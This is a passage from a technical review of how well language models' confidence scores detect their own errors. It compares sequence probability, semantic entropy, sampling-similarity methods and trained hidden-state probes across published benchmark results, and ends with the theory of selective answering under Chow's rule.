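Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested which problem does more damage. They used base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). The models answered with greedy decoding, in a few words or in a full sentence, and Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers. For answers of a few words, sequence probability had an average AUROC of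 72.0%, against 71.3% for the average log-probability. For full sentences, the figures were 61.7% and 54.7%. Averaging therefore hurt most on the longer answers, which it should have helped. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since most tokens are easy and the few unlikely ones carry the information. (Length itself may also have helped sequence probability, if longer answers were wrong more often or the grader marked them down.)

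Other tests give a less one-sided result. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 confidence methods. In its TriviaQA test without written reasoning, the average log-probability had an AUROC one to three points higher than that of sequence probability for three of four small models.

### Semantic entropy

Sequence probability also falls when a model has several ways to word the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The top sequence has a probability of 0.6, but the top meaning has 0.9. The entropy of the three sequences is 0.90 nats, and it falls to 0.33 nats once the two Paris answers are grouped. If the three answers were "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" with the same probabilities, grouping would leave the entropy at 0.90 nats. The top sequence probability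 and the ungrouped entropy are the same in both cases, so neither score distinguishes different wordings from different answers.

Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings. Aichberger and colleagues trace it to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023). The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Compare the answers using an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
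3. Estimate the probability of each group $c$, either from the sequence probabilities of the answers in it or from its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c)$$

The version that only counts samples, called discrete semantic entropy, also works with models that hide their token probabilities.

Sampling and comparing answers takes considerable computation. With ten samples, the model writes eleven answers instead of one, counting the answer it shows the user. The ten samples form 45 pairs, and the entailment model checks each pair in up to two directions, for a total of up to 90 checks.

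Some related methods measure how similar the sampled answers are instead of grouping them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes their common recipe, which is to sample several answers, compute the similarity between every two of them, and reduce the resulting table to one number. A method called Deg in effect uses one minus the average similarity. If nine of ten samples say "Paris", one says "Lyon", and similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.82 (counting each answer's similarity to itself), so Deg gives an uncertainty of 0.18. Another method, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings, which is two here. In practice, similarities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so these methods can treat answers as partly similar when they overlap without being equivalent.

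Aichberger and colleagues also mention efforts to improve semantic entropy, including work on better grouping, their own 2025 method for sampling more varied answers, and attempts to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations. They left these extensions out of their comparison, so its results apply only to the established versions. Ou and colleagues included one extension, semantic density, in the same TriviaQA test. Its AUROC was within one percentage point of semantic entropy's for all four models.

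### The argument for using a single answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue that sequence probability has the same theoretical standing as entropy, although entropy seems the natural measure of uncertainty for a distribution over answers and sequence probability a crude shortcut. Their argument uses scoring rules, which give a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities.

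Take the model's distribution over answers as the forecast, and draw an answer $y'$ from that same distribution. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\log P(y' \mid x)$, and its average is the entropy. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if $y'$ is the most likely answer, $y^*$, and 1 if it is any other answer. Its average is

$$1 - P(y^* \mid x)$$

The logarithmic and zero-one rules are both proper. In the Paris example, the logarithmic rule gives 0.90 nats and the zero-one rule gives 0.4. Sequence probability is therefore the right score under the zero-one rule, provided the answer is the most likely one.

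The same argument applies when answers are grouped by meaning. With the two Paris answers grouped, the logarithmic rule gives the semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, and the zero-one rule gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. But finding the probability of the top meaning requires sampling, so the zero-one version would save little computation. Aichberger and colleagues did not test it.

The derivation does not show that sequence probability predicts errors better than entropy. Both averages measure only how much the model's own answers vary. The full formula also has a term for how far the model differs from other models that fit the training data equally well. Neither score estimates that term, so a model that has learned something false can look certain by both measures.

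Finding the most likely answer is also difficult, because greedy decoding can miss it. If the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the greedy answer has probability 0.30. An answer whose first token has probability 0.4 and whose continuation has probability 0.9 is more likely, at 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers at each step, but it takes more computation. Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer anyway and call its negative log-likelihood G-NLL. This score ranks answers in the same order as their sequence probability. Using beam search instead improved error detection only slightly.

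Sampling adds its own error. In the Paris example, ten samples have a 35% chance of never including "Lyon", which would make the discrete semantic entropy 0 instead of 0.33. If the evaluator estimates the ungrouped entropy by averaging $-\log P$ over ten samples, the standard error is 0.18 nats, and halving it takes forty samples. The greedy answer's probability has no sampling error. Aichberger and colleagues ran simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, small enough to compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the highest sequence probability, while the entropy estimates varied a lot even with multiple samples. Real answers have a far larger vocabulary, so the simulation supports the argument only loosely.

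### Results on short answers

Across all tests, Aichberger and colleagues found an average AUROC of 72.1% for sequence probability and 70.7% for discrete semantic entropy, the best of five sampling methods. Each sampling method used ten answers, at a temperature chosen for each benchmark on separate questions. Sequence probability had the higher AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method, but it was significantly higher in only five. When the system answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores, its average accuracy was 72.9% with sequence probability and 71.8% with discrete semantic entropy. The main practical advantage of sequence probability is therefore that it needs one answer instead of eleven.

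The lead also depended on the benchmark. The table shows AUROCs averaged across the six models for short answers graded by Llama 3.1 70B. The last column uses average log-probabilities to weight the groups of answers.

| Benchmark | Sequence probability | Discrete semantic entropy | Length-normalised semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| SVAMP | 76.0% | 76.1% | 75.2% |
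| Natural Questions | 68.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% |

Discrete semantic entropy matched sequence probability on SVAMP and was slightly ahead on Natural Questions. Only on TriviaQA was it clearly behind.

LM-Polygraph, the software and benchmark behind Vashurin and colleagues' study, shows a similar pattern with two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. On MMLU, sequence probability ranked first for Stable LM and second for Mistral. MMLU answers are single letters, so sampling methods have no variation in wording to remove. Sequence probability also ranked second for Mistral on CoQA, which asks short conversational questions about a passage, but sampling methods generally did well on both CoQA and TriviaQA. These models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rankings.

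The results of Ou and colleagues look much worse for sequence probability. They tested Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA when the models answered without written reasoning:

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.7% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
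| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.8% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% |

Sequence probability scored 22 points below semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 3B and 9 points above it for Qwen3 4B. The standard errors are well under one point, so chance can't explain these differences.

The calibration figures suggest that the Llama models may have kept writing after they had answered, so that most of the tokens had nothing to do with the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ECE and the Brier score of sequence probability were both 0.52. This would happen if the score were close to zero on every question and the model were right about half the time, which fits the other figures for this model. Sequence probabilities that low are unusual for a short trivia answer but normal for long text. The average log-probability did little better, at 60.6%, as it would if irrelevant tokens dominated it too. Qwen3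 4B's ECE was only 0.22. If this explanation is right, the apparent difference between models comes largely from the length of their output, and cutting off the text after the answer might restore much of the simple score's value.

The other two benchmarks provide less evidence about short answers. Without written reasoning, the small models got very few GSM8K problems right, and HumanEval has few problems, so the standard errors were often 3 to 5 points. Most of the differences between sequence probability and semantic entropy were about that size. One of the larger differences was for Llama 3.2 3B on HumanEval, where the AUROC was 43.0% for sequence probability, 55.1% for semantic entropy and 61.4% for Deg.

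Ou and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average performance on seven measures for the Qwen and Llama models. When the models answered without written reasoning, Deg and EigV came first and sequence probability second, ahead of semantic entropy. This ranking combines discrimination with calibration, so a method can rank higher if its values happen to be close to the accuracy.

Sampling did not always work well either. Ou and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3 as a model without accessible token probabilities, so they could not test sequence probability on it. Deg's AUROC for DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA was 57.3%, far lower than for the much smaller Llama models. Taking more samples would not help when a model repeats the same error in every sample, as GPT-4o mini sometimes did in van Buuren's test.

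### Results on longer answers

None of the scores that Aichberger and colleagues tested worked well on full-sentence answers. Sequence probability had a higher average AUROC than discrete semantic entropy for the three base models (63.7% versus 59.8%), but a lower one for the three chat models (59.7% versus 61.3%). The favourable overall result for sequence probability on sentences therefore came from the base models, while most people use chat models.

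Vashurin and colleagues measured the effect of length over a wider range by pooling results from question answering, maths, translation and summarisation. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the system rejects its least confident ones. The ratio is 0 when the order of rejection is random and 1 when it is the best possible, and it works with graded quality as well as with right and wrong answers. The table gives the ratio by output length in characters.

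| Length of output | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

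Sequence probability performed better than semantic entropy at lengths up to 24 characters and worse from 25 characters on. Deg performed better than sequence probability from seven characters on. Mean token entropy was worse than sequence probability at every length, and perplexity was better in only one row, so averaging over tokens did not solve the length problem.

The table does not isolate the effect of length, however, because output length varies with the task. The shortest outputs are typically answer letters for MMLU, and the longest include maths solutions and summaries. Sequence probability performed well below the best methods on the GSM8K maths problems. On summaries, most scores based on the token probabilities of one output ranked the summaries no better than a random order. A model can summarise an article in many equally good ways, so a low sequence probability is weak evidence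 of a bad summary.

Ou and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by also asking the same models to reason in writing before answering. With reasoning, the AUROC of sequence probability for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA fell from 84.7% to 65.4%, while that of semantic entropy rose from 75.3% to 86.2% and that of Deg rose from 75.7% to 88.2%. Sequence probability went from the best of the three methods to the worst on the same model and benchmark. Reasoning may also change which answers are right, so length may not be the only cause.

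On GSM8K, where Qwen3 4B was right about 83% of the time with written reasoning, the ECE of sequence probability was 0.82, so nearly all the sequence probabilities must have been close to zero. They still ranked the answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 66.4%, but semantic entropy reached 73.5% and Deg 87.2%. The sequence probability of a whole solution includes the model's uncertainty about every choice of words. The sampling methods measure whether solutions agree on the result, which they can do even if every one of those choices differs.

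### Scoring the claims within a long text

Scoring small pieces of the text separately is one way to avoid the length problem. Amit and colleagues did this for outputs with separate entries, such as matrices. Ordinary prose has no such entries, so an evaluator must first extract the claims and find the tokens that express each one. Sampling methods are hard to use here because another sample may not contain the same claim.

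Vashurin and colleagues tested scores for individual claims in generated biographies of 100 people. They used GPT-4 to label whether each claim was true, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 97 English claims. For 2,499 claims written by a chat version of Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 65% for the probability of a claim's tokens, 62% for perplexity and 64% for the highest token entropy.

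A method called claim-conditioned probability reached 74%. It replaces tokens in the claim with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, so doubt between two synonyms doesn't count as doubt about the fact. Like semantic entropy, it separates meaning from wording, but it doesn't need to sample whole answers. It led in English, Arabic and Russian and tied for first in Chinese. There, the probability of a claim's tokens had an AUROC of 51%, no better than guessing.

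### Binned confidence for free text

Binning can convert semantic entropy, or any of the other scores, into an estimated chance of being right, as it does for multiple-choice questions. With free text, however, someone has to grade each labelled answer, and the grade may be a quality score instead of right or wrong, so Vashurin and colleagues use the average quality in each bin as the confidence. Discrete semantic entropy also has few possible values. Ten samples can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so many questions get the same score. All the questions on which the ten samples agree have an entropy of zero, so binning can't separate the right answers among them from the wrong ones.

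Vashurin and colleagues compared binning with two label-free conversions that rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. They also tested isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never rises as uncertainty increases. For almost every score, binning and isotonic regression had clearly lower squared error between confidence and quality than the label-free conversions. Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression because their version keeps the order of the answers, while binning can change it unpredictably. They fitted and tested both methods on the same mixture of all their tasks, so the results don't show how well either would work on a new task.

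## Do methods trained to detect errors do better?

Methods trained on labelled answers usually detect errors better than entropy or maximum probability when the new questions resemble the training questions. On other questions they often lose that advantage, and some do worse than the simple scores. These methods use labels to learn a new score, unlike binning and Platt scaling, which use labels to adjust an existing one.

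### Trained detectors for BERT

Varshney and colleagues ran a large early comparison in 2022 with BERT, a small language model that picks a label or marks an answer in a passage instead of writing text. Their 17 datasets covered language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), duplicate detection and question answering. Some test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, some from other datasets, and some from adversarial datasets, which are designed to trip models up. They compared maximum probability with these methods:

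- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the model 10 or 30 times on the same question, switching off a different random set of internal units each time, and combines the predictions.
- **Label smoothing** changes how BERT learns. The training target for the right label is a little below 100%, which discourages overconfidence. The score is still the maximum probability.
- **Random-forest calibrators** are sets of decision trees that predict whether BERT's answer is right from the length of the text, BERT's probabilities and, on some tasks, the label it chose. Kamath, Jia and Liang had tested this design on question answering in 2020. One version learns from right-or-wrong labels. The other learns from a graded target, $(1+m)/2$ for a right answer and $(1-m)/2$ for a wrong one, where $m$ is the maximum probability.
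- **A text calibrator** is another BERT model that reads the whole input and predicts whether the answer is right.

Dropout reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (with risk as a percentage) by an average of only 0.28 on familiar language inference data and 0.08 on unfamiliar data. On adversarial data, every method did worse than maximum probability. Dropout increased the area there by about 1.75 on duplicate detection, and calibration increased it by 1.27 on language inference. Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's failure to the poor accuracy of the individual predictions on adversarial questions, which combining the predictions does not fix.

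The random-forest calibrators gained most on a dataset where BERT's accuracy depended on the label it chose. BERT was right 94% of the time when it answered "entailment" but only 76% of the time when it answered "neutral". A calibrator can learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" answers, which maximum probability cannot do. But that pattern may not hold on another dataset. The text calibrator did worse than maximum probability in nearly every test, even on familiar data.

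### How a correctness probe works

Language models offer a richer source of information than BERT's label probabilities. A model processes text in layers, and each layer, not just the final one, has a hidden state (a list of numbers) for every token. A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right:

1. Collect right and wrong answers to labelled questions. The model can write them, or the researcher can supply them.
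2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Fit a weight for each number in $h$ and a constant $b$, so that the formula below gives high values for right answers and low values for wrong ones.
4. Choose the best layer on questions left out of the fitting, and test the probe on fresh ones.

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

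The formula has the same form as Platt scaling, but with thousands of inputs instead of one. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a probe of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights. When there are fewer labelled answers than weights, many sets of weights can fit the training answers perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

A simpler rule can work about as well as a trained probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions and averaged them separately for right and wrong answers. They then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. Across nine models, this rule's AUROC was within two percentage points of a trained probe's.

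Other probes use attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely each attention head spreads its weights $a_j$, using $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.46, and a single weight of 1 gives 0. The researchers expected wide spreads to accompany errors, because training tends to sharpen the attention patterns behind associations the model has learned. The average spread over all heads is a confidence score that needs no labels. A probe can instead learn a separate weight for each head's spread.

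### Probes against output-based scores

Ostmeier and colleagues tested these scores on five chat models' own answers. The models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the benchmarks had training data: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require several facts) and MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams). On these three, token entropy had an average AUROC of 65%, and the untrained attention score averaged 72%. Probes trained on the same benchmark reached about 87%, whether they used attention or hidden states.

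A gain of more than 20 points is large, but it was measured against token entropy, a weaker baseline than sequence probability, which Ostmeier and colleagues did not test. Most of their models also wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before answering, and simple scores do best when answers are short. The probes had up to 30,000 training examples per benchmark, although a fifth of the data gave similar results.

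Cho and colleagues found an even larger gap on TruthfulQA. They compared probes with token entropy, semantic entropy and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51% | 56% | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 51% | 60% | 45% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 55% | 53% | 92% |
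| Qwen2 7B | 52% | 58% | 64% | 94% |

These AUROCs overstate the probes' advantage in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the right and wrong answers. Before the first token of an answer, the model's next-token distribution is the same whichever answer follows, so the entropy at that point cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. When Plaut and colleagues let models choose their own answers, maximum probability had an average AUROC of at least 66% on TruthfulQA.

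The advantage also depended on the benchmark. On three ordinary benchmarks, including SciQ (school science) and FEVER (claim checking), P(True) scored 93% to 95% for Qwen2 7B, and the distance-to-average rule scored 91% to 97%. Cho and colleagues conclude that hidden states are clearly better only on questions that invite misconceptions, where a model can be confident of a wrong answer.

Supplied answers can also give a detector clues unrelated to the model's knowledge. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a baseline that compares only the wording of right and wrong answers. It had an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, a benchmark of invented errors, and 69% on TruthfulQA. Wording probably doesn't explain all of Cho and colleagues' result, since their probe still reached 93% on paraphrased answers it had not seen, and answer length alone gave only 54%.

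Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose HaluBench because it has freely generated answers. On it, two hidden-state probes had AUROCs of about 91% for Llama 3.3 70B, while detectors that used no labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether a response is supported by the passages supplied with it, all 22 of their methods had AUROCs between 43% and 57%. *Grounding Probes* (2026) later reached 88% to 89% there with linear probes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth responses for training and testing combined, which may partly explain the difference.

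### What happens on new questions

The most controlled test of transfer is Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 US medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. They asked four chat models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether each answer was correct, and trained probes on the hidden states for the textbook style. On new textbook-style questions, the mean AUROC was 77.5%. They then changed one thing at a time:

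| Change from the training questions | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialties absent from the training data | 3 points |
| Patient language, clinical shorthand or slang | 10 points |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 12 points |
| Questions from MedMCQA | 21 points |

The loss from new wording is uncertain, because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. With other ways of choosing the layer, the loss ranged from 8 to 16 points. The loss on MedMCQA was larger however the layer was chosen, and left AUROCs of only 52% to 60%. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions made no difference (56.1% before, 55.9% after). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is the way MedMCQA's wrong options are written, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it directly.

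The probes also beat token entropy by 13 to 31 points in this study, but this is weak evidence about entropy as a confidence score. Entropy here measures how sure the model is of its verdict, not which verdict it gave. It is 0.20 nats whether the model answers "yes, correct" or "no, incorrect" with 95% probability. P(True) does distinguish the two, and it roughly matched the probe for the two larger models.

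Cho and colleagues saw transfer fail more completely. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 39% and 66% on three other benchmarks. On HaluEval they scored 18% to 47%, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 99%, though the wording of HaluEval's answers gives nearly as good a result without any model. Training on several benchmarks at once raised the average AUROC on a benchmark left out of training to between 73% and 91% for five chat models, but the older GPT-2 models hardly improved.

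Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compared transferred probes with sequence probability. They made the training data progressively less like the test data while keeping the amount constant. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for a probe on the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over three datasets.

| Probe's training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers |
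|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe was slightly better than sequence probability for Llama when it was trained on data from the dataset it was tested on, and worse in every other case. Of the other probes that Stacey and colleagues tested, only a hybrid that included sequence probability beat sequence probability after transfer to a different dataset, and it did so by only 0.02. On long answers, sequence probability was useless, and the probe worked only when its training data came from the same dataset.

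Variety in the training data seems to matter more than similarity of task. Training on several datasets from a different task gave better results on short answers than training on one dataset from the same task, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' findings. The grading method also matters. After training on a different task, Llama's probe kept about two thirds of its original short-answer performance when a language model graded the answers, compared with about half in the table, where an automatic factual-consistency score was used.

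A detector that uses only the question is even more fragile. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 labelled questions to predict which ones a small model would answer correctly. The classifiers used a numerical summary of the question's text, without the model's answer or hidden states. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

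| Model | MMLU-Pro: classifier | MMLU-Pro: average log-probability | TriviaQA: classifier | TriviaQA: average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 71% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 65% | 51% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 68% | 56% | 72% |

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens matched or beat the classifier on MMLU-Pro. On TriviaQA, the classifier performed close to chance. It had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro questions were hard, which helped little on TriviaQA.

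### Giving the simple score the same labels

Comparing a trained detector with an untrained score can be unfair, because only the detector is trained on labelled answers. This matters less for discrimination, because using those labels to fit Platt scaling to maximum probability would not raise its AUROC. A detector needs information beyond maximum probability to rank the answers better.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested how much additional information helps. They trained the same kind of linear classifier, with the same labels, on 19 kinds of input from each model, including sequence probability, entropy, the ten highest token probabilities, attention patterns and hidden states. With a single number as input, such a classifier amounts to Platt scaling. On seven question-answering benchmarks, hidden states and attention patterns were among the best inputs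 when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. In that setting, the advantage of probes therefore comes from the model's internal signals as well as the labels.

On a new benchmark, that advantage shrank considerably. The ten highest token probabilities and a compact measure of how much the internal signals vary kept more of their performance. Replacing the linear classifier with larger neural networks generally made transfer worse.

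Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven benchmarks together and applied them to factual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. No type of method was consistently best. The probes were among the best methods for Qwen3 8B, but for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores that needed no training were often as good as the probes or better.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) also fitted entropy to labels before comparing it with a probe, but the task was to predict whether a model would be misled by shortcuts in physics questions, not whether its answer was right. The fitted entropy had an AUROC of 72.7%, and the probe's was 3.3 points higher. With only 135 groups of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −7.4 to 14.1 points, so the study doesn't establish which has the higher AUROC. Entropy had the lower calibration error.

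Labels greatly improve the calibration of both kinds of score. The raw medical probes had an average ECE of 0.341, so they were no better calibrated than an overconfident chat model. Platt scaling, which is fitted to labels, reduced the error to 0.135.

In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) used labelled answers to train BERT to predict, from a question and a model's answer, whether the answer was right. They compared it with sequence probability, both with and without Platt scaling, which also uses labels. The results below are for five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters on Natural Questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. The BERT results are for the version trained on one model's answers with the standard loss.

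| Score | ECE | Area under accuracy-coverage curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.31–0.48 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Sequence probability with Platt scaling | 0.23–0.28 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Trained BERT | 0.03–0.09 | 0.58–0.66 |

BERT was far better calibrated, but sequence probability ranked the answers better for four of the five models. When the prompt included solved examples, BERT ranked them better for all five. The better score for deciding which answers to withhold can therefore depend on the prompt.

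The Platt scaling seems to have fitted badly, and a better fit would probably have closed at least part of the calibration gap. Its Brier score was about 0.29 for most of these models, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Platt scaling can do that by setting $a$ and $b$ to zero.

### Labels, access and cost

| Method | Labelled answers | Access needed | Extra work per question |
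|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum or sequence probability | None for ranking | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| The same with Platt scaling or binning | Tens to hundreds | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Classifier on the question's text | Hundreds | Question only | Under 1 millisecond |
| Correctness probe | Often 128–256, more for best results | Hidden states or attention | Small if the states are saved |
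| Sampling methods | None for ranking | Text of the answers | Often ten more answers |

Srey and colleagues found that probes reached a useful AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and that more labels improved it only modestly. Cho and colleagues give a lower figure of 25 labels for 90% of the full AUROC on GPT-2. The AUROC was 69% with 25 labels and 76% with 100. Guessing gives 50%, so 25 labels provided less than three quarters of the improvement over guessing that 100 labels did. Each new kind of question may also need its own labels.

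Running a probe takes little time compared with sampling. On Hussain and Kantarcioglu's hardware, extracting the hidden states took about 10 milliseconds per prompt. A standard probe then added 111 milliseconds, and a more elaborate one added 1.2 seconds. A classifier on token probabilities added 2 milliseconds.

Nguyen's question classifier ran in under a millisecond, but labelling its training data took about two hours and cost about $25 per model. Its main advantage is that it runs before the model answers, so a system can send a hard question straight to a stronger model. Log-probability is available only after the small model has written its answer, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds on average.

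Access to hidden states is often the harder limit, since most commercial chatbots don't expose them. A probe can instead use the hidden states of an open model that reads the finished response, as in *Grounding Probes*. This requires one run of the open model per response. The probes in that paper did much better than asking the same open models whether a response contained unsupported claims, which gave AUROCs of 42% to 73%.

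## Why are the simple scores hard to beat?

Neither sampling methods nor probes consistently rank a model's short answers better than the token probabilities from a single run, although they take more work. There are four plausible reasons, each of which applies only under certain conditions. First, maximum probability is the best possible score if the model's probabilities are accurate. Second, many calibration methods can't change the ranking. Third, when the answer is a single token, sampling only adds noise. Fourth, flawed grading can hide real differences between methods or create false ones.

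### Chow's rule

Suppose the probability that a model gives each option is the true chance that the option is right. The system answers with the top option, so its chance of error on question $x$ is $1 - m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the maximum probability. If it answers a set $A$ of questions, its expected risk is

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x \in A} \bigl(1 - m(x)\bigr)$$

For a given number of answers, the risk is lowest when $A$ contains the questions with the highest maximum probabilities. Any other choice answers some question with a lower maximum than one it withholds. If the system answers a question at 0.6 and withholds one at 0.8, swapping them reduces the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing coverage. Repeating such swaps leads to Chow's rule, which answers every question above a single threshold and withholds every question below it.

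*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best strategy is to answer when the chance of error is below a threshold, whether the goal is to minimize the total penalty for errors and abstentions, to answer as many questions as possible within a limit on risk, or to minimize risk at a given coverage. Only the threshold differs between these goals. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should answer whenever the maximum probability is above 0.8.

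Entropy has no such guarantee, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. In the earlier four-option example, it ranks probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 as more confident than 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. If a system had 100 questions of each kind and could answer only half of them, choosing them by entropy would lead to 50 errors on average, compared with 45 for maximum probability.

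The guarantee for maximum probability no longer holds when some errors are worse than others. The general rule ranks questions by expected loss, which equals $1 - m(x)$ only if every error has a loss of 1. Suppose a model gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 and "malignant" 0.1, and missing a malignant tumour has a loss of 20. Answering "benign" then has an expected loss of 2. On another question, the top option has a probability of 0.7 and an error has a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.3. Maximum probability and entropy would both rank the tumour question first, despite its higher expected loss.

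### When the probabilities are inaccurate

Chat models are usually overconfident, so their probabilities overstate the true chances of a correct answer. But selective answering only requires ranking the questions correctly. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that any score that ranks questions by expected loss allows the same optimal selection. If the true chances on three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the model's probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the system still withholds the third question first. It can't use the threshold from Chow's rule, though, so someone has to find a new one with labelled questions.

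*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a single fixed threshold only has to know which side of it each probability falls on. If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.8, so it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

However, good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score ranks questions correctly. Pretraining tends to make base models calibrated on average, but Chow's rule needs the right probability for each question. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 on 50 history questions and 50 maths questions, and gets all the history questions but only 30 of the maths questions right. It is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. If the system can answer only half of the questions, maximum probability gives it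 no basis for choosing between them, and the expected error rate is 20%. With a score that took the subject into account, the system could answer only the history questions and make no errors.

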